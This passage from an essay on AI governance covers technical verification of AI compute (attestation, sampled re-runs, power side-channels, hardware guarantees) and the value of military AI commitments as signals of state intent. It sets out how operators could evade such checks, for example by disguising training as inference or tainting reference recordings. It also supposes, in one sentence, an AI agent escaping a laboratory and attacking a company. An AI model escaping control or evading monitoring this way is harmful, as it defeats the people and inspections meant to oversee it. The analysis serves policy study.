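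A report made at start-up is also little evidence of how the software is used afterwards. If the approved software is a general model, the hospital could ask it about tumours and then about torpedoes, and the hash would be the same.

### Keeping a record of the work

An inspector needs a record of what the chips did after they started and a way to catch false entries. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed such a system for enforcing rules on training large models. Chips would log their activity, the developer would keep records of the training run, and an inspector could re-run parts of it to see whether the results matched the records.

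*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests doing the re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar design for commercial customers, in which a protected processor recomputes sampled blocks of the work without showing the customer the model's parameters.

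Random sampling keeps the number of re-runs manageable. If 5 per cent of the segments in an operator's record are false, the chance that 59 randomly chosen segments are all accurate is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Re-running 59 segments therefore finds at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time, whether the record has ten thousand segments or ten million.

This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. AI chips do not always produce the same output when they repeat a computation, so an inspector has to tolerate small differences, and an operator might use that tolerance to hide work. If re-runs exposed only half of the false segments they reached, 59 re-runs would expose at least one about 78 per cent of the time. The sample also covers only what is in the record. If the operator leaves a fifth of its chips out of it, an inspector could re-run every segment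 and find nothing wrong.

*Compute accounting* compares recorded work with what the known chips could have done, which can reveal some work missing from the record. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified records account for 690,000, the other 30,000 might be idle time, or about 42 chips running secretly all month. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that an operator could use such totals to prove that it had not done something, such as train a model above a certain size.

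An inspector could also monitor what enters and leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device for doing this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would cover all the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and send the inspector only hashes of the traffic. The operator could watch the same signal to confirm that nothing else was leaking. The inspector could later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to account, in a protected facility, for the data behind them. They calculate that 3,200 such challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that had falsified one record in a thousand. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far the device is only a design. It would make the results of secret work harder to send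 out by cable, but would not directly prevent the work.

### Combining several checks

States can combine several verification methods, so no single one has to be sufficient. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, drawing on a review of the field and interviews with 18 experts. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

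Together, the layers have to establish that declared work is what the operator claims and that no undeclared work is happening, including at hidden sites. States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. Baker and colleagues expect operators could get round the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

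Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would add a security processor to each AI chip and put both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could issue receipts for the chip's work, or confirm that safeguards against military use were running. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie consider how rivals could trust such a device. Two blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so a back door in only one processor would not be enough to subvert it. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one compromised device.

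In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed these guarantees among mechanisms that needed research and development.

### Physical signatures

Arms inspectors have sometimes relied on a physical measurement instead of a signed record. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which carried one. Neutron readings let inspectors tell the two apart without seeing the warhead's design or taking the Soviet government's word for what was inside.

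*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no comparable measurement for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. But chips give off signals about the kind of work they are doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of current, their software could tell apart training, the use of a finished model (*inference*) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly because the chip has to update the model's parameters.

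Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference, most effectively by mixing small training updates with ordinary inference. They estimated their improved detector's success rate against this disguise at between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports similar accuracy using the chip's own readings, but only 43 per cent against the hardest disguise. Operators could also fake those readings, because their own software reports them.

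Another method needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded GPU supply current during permitted work and had a detector flag anything that looked different from it. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a day-long test it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

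The reference recording is the weak point. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold could make the detector completely miss the best-hidden run, without causing false alarms that might alert the inspector. He compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine. An alarm also shows only that the work differs from what was declared, so harmless undeclared simulations would set it off too. The test used one chip and a very small language model.

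Power is a weaker guide to how much computing took place, because the same calculation can use different amounts of energy. If a declared job could plausibly use anything from 100 to 150 units of electricity, an operator that does it with 100 can use the other 50 for secret work, and the total will still look normal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out secret work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because secret work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. Re-running the declared work and adding other restrictions reduced the figure to 0.059, which is still equivalent to the work of 5,900 chips in a data centre with 100,000.

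An inspector may be able to detect AI training from a data centre's power use, without a sensor on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes power use rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a detector used this rhythm to identify at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. The disguise also made learning less efficient, and small-scale tests suggested an operator would need roughly two to four times as much computing. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at a real data centre.

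An inspector can learn less about purpose from these signals than from the neutrons. The neutrons revealed a missile's warheads, which let inspectors distinguish the banned type from the permitted one. A chip's electric current can reveal that it is training a model, but not whether the model is for a hospital or an air force.

### What a certificate can cover

The location of a chip may be the simplest claim to check. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can travel faster than light. The main claims an operator might want to certify compare as follows:

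| Claim | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | Inspection, or timing its signed replies | Another device could answer with a stolen key |
| How much computing took place | Compute accounting, re-runs, power meters | Covers only known chips, and power alone is a loose guide |
| Whether a run was training or inference | Current probes, the rhythm of power use | Disguises, and tests only on single chips or in simulations |
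| Which code and model ran | Attestation, sampled re-runs | Needs trusted hardware and a complete record |
| What the output is for | None that works from the computation alone | Depends on what people do with the output |

Suppose a state wants to prove that a logistics model, a protein model and a code-auditing model all serve its economy.

Attestation could show that an approved version of the logistics model had run for 200 hours on certain chips. But the same version could schedule deliveries of furniture or artillery shells, since both have a weight, a volume and a destination. A trusted program might confirm that every destination was on an agreed list of civilian warehouses, but the army could collect the shells from a warehouse the next day. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie write that it would be hard for a chip to detect that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was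 dropping packages or bombs.

Inspectors can check more with the protein model, because some dangerous biology requires particular data. A developer might prove that it had excluded agreed kinds of pathogen data from the training set. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a laboratory with dangerous data could prove it was doing conventional analysis rather than training a powerful model, provided the data could not leave the building. Neither certificate would show whether a scientist wanted a new protein as a medicine or a toxin.

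A certificate for the code-auditing model would reveal almost nothing about purpose, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Neither the model nor the security processor can detect how the results will be used. A bank might prove that it had audited only software on its own computers, but if a foreign ministry uses the same operating system, any flaw the bank finds could also be a way into the ministry's computers. Aarne and Petrie use the search for software flaws to explain why a chip cannot reliably block malicious use.

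Certifying which model ran is more informative when the model can do little besides its declared job. If the hospital's chips could run only a model that reads chest X-rays, attestation would come close to proving medical use.

### Where secret work could escape the checks

Certificates cover only the chips that outsiders know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because one training run can be spread across many small sites. States would also have to find the chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie expect a census to locate most of them, but they acknowledge that a government could let some "go missing" and move them to a secret site.

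A register also has to define an AI chip, which raises the same difficulties as the performance thresholds in export rules. Aarne and Petrie think states could probably exempt consumer graphics cards, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves these cards and ordinary processors out of its survey of verification methods. Exempting consumer cards makes the register easier to manage, but small groups of them could still run or fine-tune models.

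Tampering is hard to rule out because the operator controls the building that houses the chips. An operator that extracted a chip's secret key could sign false statements about the chip's location. Inspectors could look for damaged enclosures and watch the machines with cameras, but Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model.

Small workloads are another gap. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but a single server with eight chips can run many large models. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that server does 0.008 per cent of the work. If that server's records were the only false ones, 59 random re-runs would have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one, and an inspector would need about 37,000 re-runs for a 95 per cent chance.

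A state could also train a model under inspection and then copy it to undeclared chips. The certificate for the training run would still be true but would not cover the later use. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping powerful models inside a group of certified devices that block the transfer of parameters to any device outside the group. This would not help with open-weight models, whose parameters are already public.

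Armed forces will probably keep some sites closed to outsiders. Certificates from civilian data centres could still show that some kinds of military work were not being done there. That would count against premise 4, the claim that a benign state cannot prove its intentions, but the certificates would not show what the closed sites could do. Aarne and Petrie imagine a military data centre with no outside connection that releases only short, verified statements about its work. Those statements would be credible only if the government installed, in some of its most secret buildings, hardware that both it and its rivals trusted.

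### Whether secrecy and verification can coexist

Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI will fall into the dead zone because they assume inspectors would learn too much. The strongest argument for certification is that inspectors could need to see much less. Cankaya and colleagues' device would give an inspector hashes instead of documents, and a shared data centre could re-run secret work and report only whether it matched the record. Aarne and Petrie think such tools could ease the trade-off between detection and disclosure even for some AI weapons. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the United States could replace some country-wide chip bans with checks on how buyers use the chips.

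But a spy could use the same signals as an inspector. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of AI models, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided its work internally. A rival's probe might reveal much more than whether a chip was training. A register of chip locations could also help an enemy choose targets. Kimpson's method requires the operator to declare every kind of work its chips do, and a company with many customers might not want to give a foreign government that list.

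The parties would also need hardware that they both trusted. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review which concluded that no single technique could give enough assurance against a highly capable attacker who tampered with a chip's design or manufacture. Their own device does not need a shared trusted processor, but the facility that later checked the data would still have to be protected against both sides.

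Certification therefore seems most likely to ease the trade-off for claims about the amount and type of computing, because a short answer can replace many secret records. It helps much less with claims about purpose. A hospital that needed only an X-ray model could prove a lot while disclosing very little. If it needed a general model, American officials would have to see the staff's questions, the model's answers and what the staff did with them, and attestation was supposed to make that kind of access unnecessary.

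## Promises of military restraint as evidence of intent

A government that cannot prove what its data centres are for can still promise to limit how its armed forces use AI. If a hostile government would have to give up too much to imitate the promise, the promise counts against premise 4, the claim that a benign state cannot prove its intentions. Most promises made so far would require a hostile state to give up very little.

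### When a promise carries information

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis divided the evidence states have about one another into signals and indices. A *signal*, such as a diplomatic note, has a meaning both sides understand, but a dishonest state can send it as easily as an honest one. An *index* is evidence that observers believe is tied to a state's capabilities or intentions, such as a shipyard that has stopped building warships. A state that knows what its rivals watch can manipulate indices too, as the Soviet Union did by making real antibiotics in Biopreparat's factories.

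Later theorists called statements that honest and dishonest senders can make equally easily *cheap talk*. If benign and hostile states alike would promise peace, the promise should not change anyone's estimate of whether the state making it is hostile. A *costly signal* is an act that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating.

Suppose being believed is worth 5 to a state, perhaps because its rivals would lift trade restrictions. A benign state loses 2 by restraining itself and a hostile one loses 8, because only the hostile state had plans for the weapons it gives up. The benign state would end up 3 ahead and the hostile one 3 behind, so only the benign state restrains itself and observers can tell them apart. If both states lose 2, both come out 3 ahead and restrain themselves, so the benign state's restraint gives observers no reason to trust it, even though it is a real sacrifice.

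This example assumes that both states gain equally from being believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that a hostile state on its way to a decisive capability would gain more, because avoiding a preventive attack would give it the chance to dominate others later. If being believed is worth 12 to the hostile state, it still gains 4 overall when it loses 8 through restraint. Restraint then distinguishes the two states only if the hostile state loses more than 12 through it and the benign state loses less than 5.

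How much a hostile state loses through restraint also depends on how long the restraint lasts. If it would lose 8 over a full year but can resume its programme after three months, it loses only 2.

Whether a hostile state keeps a promise also depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose breaking the promise is worth 8 to the state, but the penalty in lost trade and allies is 20 if others find out. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is 6 and the state breaks its promise, but with a 50 per cent chance it is 10 and the state keeps it. Technical checks on chips could make some promises more credible by raising the chance of discovery, even though they cannot show what a government wants.

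### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. A leader *ties hands* by making it expensive to back down later, for example through a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for breaking. A leader *sinks costs* by paying immediately, whatever happens afterwards. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more types, and CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applied all four to AI in 2023:

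| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing rules, large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres |
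| Reducible costs | Now, but later actions can offset them | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

Many of these examples would show that a government takes safety seriously, but a government planning a war would also want good testing facilities and models its engineers could understand. CSET warns that signals can be noisy and that different audiences can read them differently. American statements about building AI on democratic values, for instance, may alienate partners who do not share those values.

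Fearon was mainly interested in threats, where a leader wants to look willing to fight. Reassurance is harder because a hostile state can accept the same losses as a benign one, wait until it is stronger, and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore expect sunk and instalment costs to work poorly. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Other countries might be unable to punish a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful, and a sum that looks enormous today might look trivial after rapid growth.

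A government's aims can also change under the same leaders, because dominance may become tempting once it is within reach. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. A state might place valuable assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than what the state could gain by breaking its promise, and such an arrangement has little precedent.

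Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival sees a 40 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive capability, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 30 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. Multiplying these gives a 6 per cent chance that the rival loses its independence this way. If American restraint lowers the third estimate to 20 per cent, the overall risk falls to 4 per cent, which would matter to a rival prepared to start a war at 5 per cent. If the rival were certain of the first two, the same restraint would lower the risk only from 30 per cent to 20 per cent, still above that threshold.

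### What reassurance looked like in the 1980s

*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, studies how rivals move from mistrust to cooperation. In his theory, a trustworthy state makes a concession too large for an untrustworthy state to risk, but small enough that the trustworthy state can survive if the other side takes advantage. If the other side responds well, the two states can move on to larger concessions.

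Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks, and Western governments could watch them leave.

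Soviet officials had dismissed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons partly by claiming that the work continued in secret. Gorbachev's military cuts were harder to dismiss this way because laboratories are much easier to hide than tank divisions.

### Which AI commitments would cost a hostile state more

Scrapping missiles has no obvious AI equivalent. A government could delete a model in front of foreign inspectors, but the inspectors could not be sure no copy existed. The government could also train another model later, perhaps at lower cost.

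Patell and Guest consider building AI systems that are unable to help threaten another country's survival, or that refuse to. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a *model specification*, a document that sets out how a model should behave. But someone with access to the model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Even a model that always refused military requests might contribute to civilian research that the armed forces could later use.

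Removing an ability altogether could be a stronger commitment, but it follows from premise 1 that if economic and military uses depend on the same ability, giving it up would hurt a benign state nearly as much as a hostile one. A ban on models that can find software flaws, for example, would harm banks and hospitals as well as military hackers. Commitments are more likely to distinguish benign states from hostile ones when they concern something the civilian economy does not need.

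Limits on the weapons that AI would direct are better evidence of intent than limits on AI itself. Limiting long-range missiles is a small loss for a state that wants AI for medicine and manufacturing but a large one for a state planning a war, and outsiders can often see missile factories and test sites. Such a limit would not help against cyberattacks. A peaceful state that feels threatened may also need missiles for defence, so it could lose almost as much from the limit as an aggressive one.

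A state could also put a large share of its data centres in neutral countries. It could use them for business in peacetime, but its hosts might cut it off if it started a war. A peaceful state would give up some independence under this arrangement, while an aggressor would lose much of the computing it planned to fight with. Unlike a promise, the arrangement would take years to reverse, because the state would have to build new data centres at home and fill them with chips. But the state could still run copies of finished models on whatever computers it had kept.

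### What governments have promised

The main declarations on military AI ask for much smaller sacrifices:

| Commitment | What states gave up | Would outsiders see a breach? | How fast could a state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (revised 2023) | Some speed, because new weapons need senior review | Rarely, since the reviews are internal | Quickly, by a waiver or a new directive |
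| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Very little | Rarely | At once |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Almost nothing that either leader wanted | Probably not | At once on paper, more slowly in launch systems |
| REAIM's A Coruña document (2026) | Very little | Rarely, since sharing information is optional | At once |
| Trump–Xi understanding (2026) | Unclear | Probably not | At once |

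Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, so a rival would be more likely to learn of a new policy than of a secret exception. Anthropic's contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare went further than the directive.

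The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It calls for legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. An early version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 omitted this.

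A state planning a war would also want reliable weapons and well-trained crews. Following the declaration may therefore show that a government wants to avoid accidents or obey the laws of war, but it is weak evidence of whether the government plans to attack anyone.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is weak evidence of peaceful intent, because each leader already had a strong reason not to let a machine make that decision, whatever his plans for other countries. It was still useful evidence that both governments feared an accidental nuclear war, and officials on each side could cite it if someone proposed automating a launch.

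### Fewer signatures at each summit

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), China and the United States both endorsed the text from The Hague in 2023, only the United States endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. More than 60 countries endorsed the Seoul text. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed during the summit. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan.

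The A Coruña document, REAIM (2026), asks states to keep audit trails, train operators and make sure people remain accountable for decisions. It encourages them to share information about policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security", and to explore visits to facilities on the same condition. A government can therefore comply without showing a rival anything it considers sensitive. RSIS notes that the document left out an expert commission's recommendation for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. It also reports that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against a 2025 UN resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

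A government may refuse to make even such an easy promise because it dislikes the forum or fears that one promise will lead to another, so a refusal is not necessarily alarming. Refusal also did not distinguish the two superpowers, since both refused. The American reversal reveals more about how long such promises last. The Biden administration endorsed the first two texts and the Trump administration declined to endorse the third, so a rival that relied on American support for the process could have been right in 2024 and wrong in 2026.

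### The American–Chinese dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". Neither announcement limited what either side could build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up".

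On 10 November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

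Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", a remark quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, and mentioned no specific military promise. Bessent did not define a "major" action, so either government could describe an autonomous drone attack as minor.

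The Shenzhen understanding is weak evidence about either side's intentions. Washington did not treat it as a reason to relax its technology controls, and new US restrictions on remote access to chips took effect the day the leaders met.

The incident channel could still be valuable. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish arms control, which limits weapons, from *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. The hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis gave each side a way to explain itself in an emergency, though it did not show that either was peaceful. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked an American company, a prompt warning might stop Washington from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. Repeated, accurate warnings would also be some evidence of good faith, especially if a government reported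 an embarrassing incident that its rival had not discovered.

### Whether intentions can be known at all

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can learn much about one another's intentions, even from costly signals. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that intentions exist in leaders' minds, where outsiders cannot observe them, and that the available evidence is consistent with both good and bad intentions. A state may reduce its army because it is peaceful, short of money, or hoping its rivals will relax. Its leaders may also change their minds. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), he maintains that American policymakers remained far from confident about Soviet intentions even in the late 1980s.

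Kydd and the political scientist Charles Glaser disputed Rosato's argument in an exchange, *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2016). In their theories, a state can cooperate without being nearly certain that its rival is benign. It compares what it would gain from a benign rival with what it would lose to a hostile one, so evidence well short of proof can change its decision.

They disagree partly about how much confidence a state needs. If cooperating with a benign rival gains a state 3 units and cooperating with a hostile one loses it 7, it should cooperate once it is more than 70 per cent sure that the rival is benign. A signal that raises its confidence from 50 to 80 per cent would then be enough to justify cooperation. If a hostile rival could inflict a loss of 97, the state would have to be more than 97 per cent sure, and the same signal would not change its decision.

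The end of the Cold War supports Glaser and Kydd's view that incomplete evidence is valuable. Western governments agreed to large arms reductions with Gorbachev while some of their officials still doubted him. But both sides kept enough nuclear weapons to survive misjudging the other. Rosato's pessimism is more persuasive for AI if a rival might gain a decisive capability, because misjudging it could then be fatal. If nuclear deterrence would survive advances in AI, states could more safely act on weaker evidence.

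### Limiting behaviour instead of capability

States can also cooperate without settling what a rival intends, for example by limiting behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest for technologies in the dead zone. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the battlefield use of chemical and biological weapons but not their production. Similarly, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how warships and aircraft behaved near one another, including a ban on simulated attacks, but did not limit the number of ships or require inspections.

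An agreement on cyber espionage shows how such a limit might apply to a technology closer to AI. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their companies. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. They didn't need to inspect Chinese computers to do so because the victims had evidence on their own networks, but investigators still had to work out who was responsible and whether the theft was for commercial gain.

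Comparable rules for AI might forbid attacks on power grids or on the networks that control nuclear weapons. These rules would be easier to check than a promise of human control, since a missile strike can look the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. A state could keep records of who approved each strike, but a rival would have to trust those records.

The disadvantage, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that other states can respond only after the damage is done. They may also choose not to respond. Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and neither faced a penalty large enough to make it stop.

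Whether states can accept this risk depends on how much harm a single breach could do. After a warship simulates an attack, the other navy can complain and both crews can go home. But if a cyberattack disables the network that carries a country's nuclear launch orders, that country may discover the breach only when it can no longer respond.
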